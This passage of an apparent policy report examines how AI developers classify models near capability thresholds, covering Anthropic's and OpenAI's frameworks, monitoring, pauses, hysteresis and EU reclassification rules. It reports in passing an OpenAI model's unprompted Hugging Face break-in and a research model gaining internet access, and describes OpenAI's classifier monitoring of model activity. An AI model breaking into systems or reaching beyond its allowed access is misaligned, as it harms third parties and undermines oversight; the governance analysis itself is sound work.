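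Anthropic had also made ASL-3 slightly easier to meet. Eight days before the release, it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the thieves the security standard had to stop. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It may have been a sensible correction, but because Anthropic made it just before it first had to meet the standard, outsiders can't tell whether the deadline influenced it.

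Nobody has since established which side of the threshold Opus 4 was on. By February 2026, Anthropic's newer models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also ambiguous. If Opus 4 was a false positive, the mistake was fairly minor, and it led the company to develop working classifiers before it had models that needed them more.

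### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic handled a similar doubt differently in February 2026. Its AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

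Doubt of this kind had been enough for Anthropic to put Opus 4 in the stricter category. Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 in the looser one but published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The main duty above the threshold was also a written argument about misalignment, so the practical difference may have been small. But the label was more favorable than the evidence supported, and a reader who saw only the label would not have known how doubtful it was.

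Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. It said its models had approached several thresholds without clearly passing them, and called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act too, but the evidence was weak when a model had only possibly crossed one. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and the difficulty of the safeguards it had sketched for higher levels. It cited a report by the think tank RAND that found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

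Anthropic chose not to define the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat their purpose. Version 3.0 of the policy instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of safeguards that the whole industry should adopt as capabilities grow. If a model crosses one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic is no longer committed to adopting everything on the industry list unilaterally.

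Anthropic now makes its main safety argument in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. They explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards fit together, and they estimate the overall risk. This suits models just below a threshold better than a yes-or-no classification does, because the company can describe its doubts and respond to part of a risk. But it also makes the company harder to hold to account, because outsiders can show much more easily that a developer broke a promise to add particular safeguards at a particular threshold than that it broke a promise to explain itself.

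Anthropic has adjusted the new policy several times since. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that the AI research threshold refers to AI doubling the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. A model that made every researcher twice as productive could therefore still be below the threshold if progress also depended on scarce computation. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy's substance. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints members of Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, from May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

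### OpenAI's precautionary High classifications

At OpenAI, the leadership makes the final classification, and test scores don't bind it. A committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI has used this freedom several times to choose the stricter category. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described how it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a model that could use a browser and other tools, and treated it as High, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. More than a year later it classed Astra as High in biology, again only as a precaution.

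OpenAI's models approached the High threshold for hacking a few months later. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on practice hacking challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking, again without definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold.

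That release led to a dispute about what High required. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to apply the safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own that the group thought the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were needed only if a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, a condition outsiders hadn't known about. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability.

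The Hugging Face break-in in July showed why those safeguards matter, since it involved no malicious user. OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, so its framework did not require the safeguards during development. The company later tested the safeguards it already used on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

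### Astra and the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule this out for Astra, and it announced the decision the next day. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were ready.

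OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, and the stoppages are easy to confuse because they came weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Astra was not involved in the attack.

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | Immediately after the attack, with later case-by-case restarts | The Hugging Face attack |
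| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The attack and Astra together, in the August account; the attack, in the September account |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | From August 7 | Critical ability that OpenAI could not rule out |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The need for better security and stronger evidence of alignment |

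The reason for the two-week pause is the least clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that the company told reporters the same day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the attack to harden its infrastructure. These accounts can all be partly true, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole slowdown to the capability threshold, since an actual break-in came first and might have caused much of it even without the threshold.

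OpenAI's new monitoring uses small classifiers to check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computation being monitored. It has not published a figure for the rest of its response, including the paused training, though it described the cost and delay of securing its research systems as great.

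OpenAI confirmed the classification on September 1. Its experts had asked Astra to attack real, well-defended software without giving it hints. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, Astra also found a way to take full control of an operating system.

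The outside evidence was more mixed. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's description of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, and its published account describes successful attacks on two. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have made a reasonable case against it using the same results.

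Astra went on sale on September 3, two days after the confirmation and 27 days after OpenAI first said that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Most users got a restricted version. On a test of writing sample exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work, so many legitimate defenders couldn't use Astra for that work either. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring would sometimes interrupt harmless work unrelated to security.

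In this case, evidence soon showed that the precaution was justified. If OpenAI had waited for the evidence it had on September 1, its staff would have worked with a Critical model for another 25 days without the stricter rules. The same precaution in biology has been in place for over a year, and it is still unclear whether it was needed. This is probably because testers can check an exploit within hours, while a laboratory trial takes months.

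### Models that OpenAI placed below a threshold

Three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. It did so mainly because GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also below Critical, and GPT-6 Luna performed worse than GPT-6 Sol. The Safety Advisory Group cited "the totality of the evidence". OpenAI gave both models the safeguards it had designed for the GPT-5.6 family.

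The results support this decision. On a set of 22 attacks on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded ten times and Sol once. The gap was narrower on a test of finding flaws in the programs that run code in browsers, where Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 66.3%. But Sol also scored below GPT-5.6 Sol's best result on that test.

The process was less thorough than the one for Astra, though. OpenAI reports that it judged Sol and Luna with automated tests. It does not mention long attacks supervised by experts, which had provided some of the strongest evidence that Astra was Critical. With automated tests alone, OpenAI's evidence on Astra would have been a perfect score on one test that may have been contaminated and a 31.5% success rate on a newer one. Comparing a new model with its predecessor also works only if the earlier classification was right, and OpenAI had doubts about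 its benchmarks when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if each model in a series is about as capable as the last, small gains could add up to a large increase.

On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol and classed it as Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's second-strongest line of models thus went from clearly below the threshold to above it in eight weeks. This does not mean that GPT-6 Sol was misclassified, since GPT-6.2 Sol is a different model.

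OpenAI also decided in September that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. Astra scored below an unstated cutoff on the company's test of debugging real research experiments. The system card's other reasons are qualitative. Astra was better than its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and run training at frontier scale. That is a fair point, though it would apply equally to a model over the threshold. The exercise doesn't measure frontier-scale ability, so the result can't show that Astra lacks it.

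GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in self-improvement 11 weeks later, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it. The earlier decision probably made little practical difference, because Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity had already placed it under stricter security. It would have mattered more for a model below the threshold in every area.

In biology, Astra stayed below Critical on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level. It came closest when predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI kept the High safeguards and began preparing for a model that reaches Critical. It is developing four detailed attack scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to decide which abilities to watch. This is a reasonable approach when a model is below a threshold but its successors may cross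 it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's alert threshold

In spring 2025, Google DeepMind faced a case that its policy was better designed to handle. The policy set one of its critical capability levels at the point where a model could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold below this level but had not reached the level itself. The company thought a revised model might reach it within a few months.

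Google kept the model on the market and started a response plan, which included testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Google told readers that the model was close to the threshold and that the company was responding, which is more informative than saying only that the model was below it. But Google published the assessment only after it had publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so outsiders could not question the decision before people were using the model.

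In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had also passed the alert threshold without reaching the critical level. Either the forecast of a crossing within months was premature, or Google underestimated the model's capabilities. Testing more often is a small burden compared with restricting the product, so a premature alarm would have done little harm.

### How the published reasons compare

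| Model and threshold | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology (ASL-3) | Treated as above | Could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (High) | Treated as above | Precaution without definitive evidence |
| Astra in August, hacking (Critical) | Treated as above | Could not rule it out |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hacking | Below, with a response plan | Past the alert threshold only |
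| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Below, with a sabotage report | Company judgment, with admitted doubt |
| GPT-6 Astra, AI research (High) | Below | Score under the cutoff, and limited tests |
| GPT-6 Sol, hacking (Critical) | Below | No clear improvement on its predecessor |

The companies were most cautious about biology and hacking, where they could describe an attacker and had classifiers or monitoring to apply. They gave models more benefit of the doubt when the danger was that AI would speed up AI research. Google defends this difference by saying it can observe its own research directly. A less flattering explanation is that these companies are trying to build AI that speeds up research, and a classification that restricted it would affect their own work more than their customers'.

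None of the companies gave a probability with its decision. "Cannot rule out" is as hard to turn into a number as the "very unlikely" in Anthropic's Risk Report. Nobody can take the phrase literally either, because no finite set of tests can completely rule out a hidden ability.

The decisions also differ in how easily someone could show that they were wrong. OpenAI's claim that Sol had not clearly improved on its predecessor refers to published scores, so critics can check it. Anthropic's judgment about Opus 4.6 depended on subjective assessments inside the company, so outsiders would have little evidence with which to challenge it.

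### Did the policies make the companies more careful?

The best argument for these policies is that companies have repeatedly applied safeguards before they had proof that a model needed them. Anthropic ran classifiers on Opus 4 without knowing whether they were necessary, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra 25 days before it confirmed that the model was Critical. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing staff to treat safeguards as a condition of release. It also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required large developers to have such frameworks.

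Companies that write policies also do better in outside comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it has no obvious reason to favor the leading companies. But its grades compare safety practices, so they can't show whether a company placed a particular model on the correct side of a threshold.

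Critics have three main complaints, and the cases above bear on each of them.

The first is that the thresholds are too vague to bind anyone. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, praised the framework for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for covering risks from models used inside the company. But it objected that the framework didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Astra's case supports this complaint even though OpenAI made the cautious choice. The words "many" and "hardened" allowed either classification, so the outcome depended on the people deciding.

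Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and put this down to the immature science of testing. That explains why it is hard to place a model near a threshold, but not why companies can't publish more of what they already have, such as OpenAI's cutoff for the debugging test or the level of doubt at which Anthropic would have changed its mind about Opus 4.6.

The second complaint is that the companies judge themselves. OpenAI employs its advisers, its decision-makers and most of the people who run the tests. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, the company lost a dedicated group of assessors in the month of the Hugging Face attack and just before the decision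 on Astra. Even if OpenAI is right, outsiders could not confirm who was doing the assessments.

Outside testers can get some faulty safeguards fixed before a model is released. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the nonprofit's tests of an early version of that model with the external filters turned off. The model rarely refused requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, although GPT-6 Astra had usually refused them. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and a week later it received a new version that refused every such request. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the problem may never have reached users. SecureBio did not decide how OpenAI classified the model, and it had only four days between receiving access and delivering its first findings.

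The third complaint, that companies loosen their commitments as their models approach the thresholds, has the most evidence. Before April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a medium risk. Its new framework allowed it to release High models with suitable safeguards, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI answered that it would first confirm the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The new framework also dropped the Low and Medium levels, a change that *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticized. OpenAI therefore no longer has a category for a model just below High.

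Anthropic's record is similar. In October 2024, after finishing one round of testing three days late, it lengthened the time between rounds from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed tests. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety buffer its policy called for, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Anthropic added the insider exception in May 2025 and adopted the two-list policy in February 2026. Time magazine reported the two-list policy as the end of the company's central safety pledge, not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors continued.

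Kaplan's argument is serious. If a less careful company would build the same model a few months later, a pause by Anthropic might reduce the harm very little and also lose the company its influence. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. By 2026, the company might soon have had a lot to lose by keeping it. If a company will keep a promise only while it has little to lose, the public can't learn much from that promise about how the company will treat a model when it has more at stake.

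The cases suggest that companies are willing to take precautions that use about a fifth of their computation, annoy some users and cause a few weeks of delay. OpenAI's summer pauses are the strongest evidence, and Fortune reported that the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety. No company has yet kept a finished model off the market indefinitely because it could not tell which side of its own threshold the model was on. The classifications near ASL-3 and High are therefore poor evidence about how companies would act at levels where the safeguards don't exist yet.

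### OpenAI's promised revision

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to change the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite of the whole document. OpenAI more mildly said it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and release and to reflect what future models could do. It also intended to involve outside organizations.

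OpenAI has published several related documents since. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposed requiring developers to write structured safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and mentioned that the company was working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes the current safeguards for research, internal use and release. It also discloses another pause in training and evaluation, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This pause, too, was prompted by an incident rather than by a model crossing a threshold.

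OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released the day before the November post, assesses models against High and Critical levels in the same tracked categories. The company was therefore still classifying its strongest models by thresholds that it had promised three months earlier to revise.

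## Re-testing, reclassification and hysteresis

A classification describes a model on the day it was tested. Afterwards, the developer may retest it, users may find new ways to use it, and the threshold may change. Any of these can change the classification of a model near the threshold, even if its weights stay the same.

### How hysteresis works

Most thermostats turn the heating on at one temperature, say 19°C, and off at a higher one, say 21°C. In between, the heating stays as it was. With a single threshold of 20°C, the boiler would start and stop every few minutes. Applied to AI, hysteresis means that a model enters a stricter category at an upper line and leaves only if it scores below a lower one, or only after a set time.

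Suppose a model's true score is 78, the test's standard error is 5 points, and a single threshold is set at 80. The model scores 80 or more about 34% of the time. If the developer tests it twice with different questions, the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold about 45% of the time (2 × 0.34 × 0.66). If instead a score of 80 or more puts the model in the category and only a score below 70 removes it, then once the model is in the category, a re-test removes it only about 5% of the time.

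The drawback is that some models stay restricted unnecessarily. If a developer re-tested a model many times and reclassified it after each test, the model would spend the following share of its time in the stricter category.

| True score | One line at 80 | Enter at 80, leave below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 4% |
| 74 | 12% | 35% |
| 78 | 34% | 86% |
| 82 | 66% | 99% |

The model at 78 doesn't belong in the category but would spend most of its time there. But a model at 82 would almost never leave it by chance, and its developer would find it much harder to remove the model by re-testing until it got a low score. In five re-tests, that model would have an 88% chance of scoring below 80 at least once, which would be enough if there were only one line, but a 4% chance of scoring below 70 at least once.

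The expected-cost rule also supports a gap between the lines, because adding safeguards costs more than keeping them. Suppose $3 million of the $5 million in the earlier example pays for building the safeguards and $2 million for running them. With $50 million of harm at stake, the developer should add safeguards when the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 10%, but remove them only when it falls below 4%. On OpenAI's 60-question test, a model would then gain safeguards with 44 correct answers and lose them with 41 or fewer. The two lines are only about three points apart, so a regulator would need another reason, such as the risk of repeated testing, to justify a gap of ten.

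While a model stays the same, averaging all its scores works better than either rule. The average of ten independent scores has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the model at 78 would be classified correctly about 90% of the time. Hysteresis is more useful when each test takes months, or when the model keeps changing and its old scores no longer describe it.

### The EU's rule for very large platforms

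The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, already has a rule of this kind. An online platform or search engine with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, faces the law's strictest duties, including assessments of the risks it poses to society. It has four months to comply once the European Commission designates it as very large. The Commission revokes the designation only if the service stays below 45 million users for a full year. The threshold is the same in both directions, so the hysteresis comes entirely from the one-year wait.

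By November 2026, the European Commission's list showed 29 designations and one release. Roblox, designated in August with 46.6 million users, would fall below the threshold if it lost 4% of them. If the Commission then treated Roblox as it treated the one service it has released, Roblox's duties would continue for at least 16 months. The list also includes ChatGPT, because of its reach rather than its models' capabilities.

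The released service was the pornography site Stripchat, which the European Commission had designated in December 2023. According to the Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*, Stripchat asked to be released, and the Commission confirmed that it had been below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The decision came in May 2025, and the stricter duties ended four months later.

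Stripchat's operator also asked an EU court to annul the original designation, arguing that new user data showed the site had never qualified (Brandstätter, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*, 2025). If the operator is right, the site carried the strictest duties for about 17 months because it was wrongly designated, and the year-long wait for removal prolonged the error. A rule that delays removal should therefore include a quick way to correct a mistaken designation.

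The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) concluded that the 45 million threshold was well calibrated. The Commission was assessing a rule it enforces itself, and a single release from designation is too little experience to judge the exit rule.

Waiting a year makes sense for platforms because they do lose users. A model with fixed weights doesn't lose ability as it gets older, so a year without a new test provides no evidence that it is safe. Time matters more under policies like Amazon's and Meta's, which compare a model with whatever else is available now. As other tools improve, the same model gives an attacker less extra help, and it could drop below the threshold without changing. That couldn't happen under OpenAI's biology threshold, which compares models with the tools of 2021. A rule for reclassifying AI models should therefore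 depend mainly on new evidence, with a minimum waiting period only to discourage repeated attempts.

### Leaving a category under AI rules

The AI Act lets a developer ask the Commission to remove a model's classification, but only if the Commission designated that model individually. Under Article 52, in the text published by the European Commission, the developer must wait at least six months after the designation and then give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

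It is unclear whether a better test of an unchanged model would count as a new reason, because the result would be new but the ability it measured would be the same. A sensible reading would include it, since otherwise a developer would have no way to correct a designation based on a weak test.

This is only partly hysteresis. A designated model must stay in the category for a minimum period, but the Commission reassesses it under the same Annex XIII criteria it uses for designation. Models classified by their training computation don't need a separate, lower threshold for leaving the category, since the total can only grow. Such a model could fall back below the threshold only if its developer found an error in the original estimate.

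OpenAI's policy doesn't have true hysteresis either. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI decides that a model has reached a new risk tier, but it has no rule for when a model leaves one. Google's policy has two thresholds, but both apply to models as their capabilities increase. California's SB 53 has no separate threshold for leaving, so a company whose annual revenue hovers around $500 million could gain and lose the heavier duties from year to year.

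OpenAI has left open the possibility of moving Astra down from its precautionary High classification in biology, but doesn't state in the system card what laboratory result would be enough. If it published this criterion in advance, outsiders could check that it hadn't dropped the safeguards merely because they were inconvenient. The company would also have less reason to avoid precautionary classifications, since they are less burdensome if they can be reversed.

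### What triggers a re-test

OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model covered by the AI Act if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. Every six months, it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

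At that six-month check, OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The first exception is a problem for a near miss, because a developer may have to test the model again to find out whether new tools or methods have made it more capable. The second is also a problem, because people may go on using the old model after the new one is released.

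The schedule may also miss models that OpenAI has replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out ten or eleven weeks apart. At that pace, a model could stop being one of the company's most capable before its first six-month check. By contrast, the triggers in Anthropic's 2025 policy applied to existing models as well as new ones, and Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment within about a month of the trigger.

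After release, better tools, better scaffolds or more computation can take a near-miss model over a threshold without any change to its weights. The developer can also change the risk by relaxing the model's refusals for approved users. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, finds that evaluations have covered such trusted access programs less consistently than ordinary releases, and that outsiders can see little of how developers respond to worrying results after release.

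Regular re-tests catch this kind of drift only slowly. Suppose a model has a true score of 78 at release and gains half a point a month as its users improve their tools (these numbers are invented). It crosses the threshold of 80 after four months. At a six-month re-test its true score is 81, but with a standard error of 5 points it has a 42% chance of scoring below 80. At 12 months its true score is 84, and it has a 21% chance of scoring below 80 again, so there is a 9% chance that both tests miss it. Adding a safety margin based on the 10% rule would reduce the chance of a miss at six months from 42% to 7%.

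Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in reveal abilities that scheduled tests miss, but by then the harm may already have happened. Near misses found during monitoring, such as a blocked attack that the developer had thought the model incapable of, would be a better trigger for re-testing because they come earlier.

### Inheritance between related models

Developers can avoid some testing by giving a new model the same classification as a related one. OpenAI did this when it skipped the Critical biology tests for GPT-6 Luna because Luna scored lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all four High tests. If the two models were equally good and the tests independent, Luna would score lower on all four only about 6% of the time, so the results are reasonable evidence that Luna is worse at troubleshooting laboratory work.

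The Critical tests, however, measure abilities related to designing new biological threats, and a model's rank on one kind of test may not carry over to the other. GPT-6 Sol is less capable than Astra overall, but it scored slightly higher on two of the four Critical tests. It scored 0.534 against Astra's 0.528 when predicting whether altered viruses would assemble, and 0.463 against 0.45 when predicting which coronaviruses could enter which cells. These differences are small and may be noise, but they are a reason not to assume that the weaker model is weaker at everything.

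Skipping the tests was probably still safe in Luna's case. GPT-5.6 Sol was below all four Critical cutoffs, so to reach one, Luna would have had to be clearly better than Sol, which had beaten it on every High test. Skipping them would be much riskier if the older model were just under a cutoff, because a small advantage would be enough to put the new model over it.

Inheriting a stricter classification is less dangerous than inheriting a looser one. OpenAI treated Sol and Luna as High in biology and hacking, as it had their predecessors, and if that was wrong, it applied some unnecessary safeguards. If a model wrongly inherits a classification below Critical, people use it without protections it needs. A developer could reasonably let models inherit High on thin evidence while requiring separate tests before any model inherits a classification below a threshold.

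The EU Code has a formal version of this shortcut for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. Companies don't have to publish summaries for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that companies can also skip independent external evaluation if the other model has already been shown to comply. OpenAI lists "similarly safe or safer" status as a third reason not to update a report at the six-month check.

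These exemptions save effort when a small model is obviously weaker than its sibling. They work badly near a threshold, where a model could be similar to one two points below the line and still be above it. An outside evaluation would be especially useful there, but the exemption removes it.

Comparing each model only with the previous one also lets small gains add up. Suppose a developer fully tests a model with a true score of 70, then releases five successors, each two points better than the one before, so that the fifth has a true score of 80. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A two-point gain would be too small to detect reliably, so the developer could honestly call each model similar to its predecessor.

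Comparing every model with the original helps less than one might expect, because even the fifth successor differs from it by only ten points, or 1.4 standard errors. The developer needs to use a longer test, or to compare each model directly with the cutoff and leave a margin for error.

Anthropic's 2025 policy limited the drift by measuring growth from the last model that had received a full assessment. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth would have about five times as much as the starting model, enough to pass the fourfold trigger. If Anthropic had compared each model with its immediate predecessor, the growth would always have been 1.5 times and the compute trigger would never have applied. The EU Code's route would allow the same drift if a model that qualified only by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one.

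### When the line itself moves

A model can also change category because someone has changed the test, the wording of the threshold or the legal limit. When OpenAI tested Astra, it was replacing two of its three biology tests for the Critical level with three new ones, and it expects to revise the methods and cutoffs again. It also published Astra's results on the old tests, for the last time. Astra was below the cutoffs on the old and new tests, so the switch didn't affect its classification. Other developers should also report results on both sets of tests when they switch, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the model or the test caused a change in category.

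Changes in wording are harder to check. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 clarification of its AI research threshold could in principle have moved a model across it without a new test. A developer could address suspicions by classifying its current models under both the old and new wording and publishing the results.

The Digital Services Act has a more predictable method. The European Commission must adjust the 45 million figure if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. According to the Commission, the population had grown by 2.7 million, or about 0.6%, by October 2025, so the figure stayed the same. Like the gap in a thermostat, the 5% requirement prevents small population changes from moving the line.

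The AI Act has no such formula for its compute threshold. The Commission can amend the threshold of 10^25 FLOP through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers that the European Parliament or the Council can revoke. It has a similar power over the criteria for designating individual models. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold. But the stricter category is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, so growth in the computation those models use would be a reason to raise it.

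California leaves the decision to its legislature. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes. This is slower than a delegated act, but lawmakers have to vote on any change in public.

Raising a compute threshold could remove many models from a regulatory category at once. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, every model between the old and new figures would lose the presumption that it poses systemic risk, even though none had become safer. The Commission could apply hysteresis by keeping those models in the category until their developers showed, with current tests, that they no longer belonged there.

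## What duties a model just below a threshold should carry

A re-test can correct a wrong classification months later, but until then a regulator has to decide how to treat a model just below the threshold. It could impose no extra duties, the full duties of the level above, or something in between. It could also drop fixed categories and ask the developer to argue that each model is safe, or place the duties on the company regardless of how any one model scores.

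Three invented models show how much these answers differ. A hosted model, which people can use only through its developer's servers, gets 79 of 100 questions right on a biology test with a cutoff of 80. An open-weight model gets the same score. A start-up trains a third model with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 4% below the EU's compute threshold, and hasn't tested it for dangerous abilities. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for V3, the third model's training run would cost about $11 million, so a fairly small company could afford it.

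| Answer | Hosted model (79 against 80) | Open-weight model (79 against 80) | Start-up's model (4% under) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra duties | On sale with ordinary safeguards | Weights public for good | Documentation only |
| Full duties | Filters and strong security before release | No release of the weights | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| Intermediate tier | Monitoring, and a re-test within months | Hosted first, weights after a re-test | Notice to the regulator and a round of cheap tests |
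| Safety argument | Must show that the safeguards are enough | Must hold even after strangers retrain the model | Must show that the model lacks dangerous abilities |
| Duties on the company | Depends on the company's size | Depends on the company's size | Probably exempt |

### No extra duties

The first argument for leaving these models alone is legal certainty. The start-up can calculate its training operations in advance and budget for any duties that follow. If the law also covered models "close to" the threshold, the start-up would have to pay lawyers to find out whether its model was included. Ordinary law would still apply to the start-up, including liability for negligence. A developer that knew its model had scored one point below a biology cutoff would struggle to persuade a court that the danger was unforeseeable.

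The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gave this argument an economic form in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, has its content fixed in advance. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to work out the content afterwards. Rules cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and enforce because people have to settle the same question again in each case. A rule is therefore worth writing if

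N × (s − r) > F

where N is the number of cases, s and r are the costs of settling one case under the standard and under the rule, and F is the extra cost of writing the rule. If a rule costs $10 million more to write and saves $200,000 per case (these numbers are invented), it pays for itself after 50 cases.

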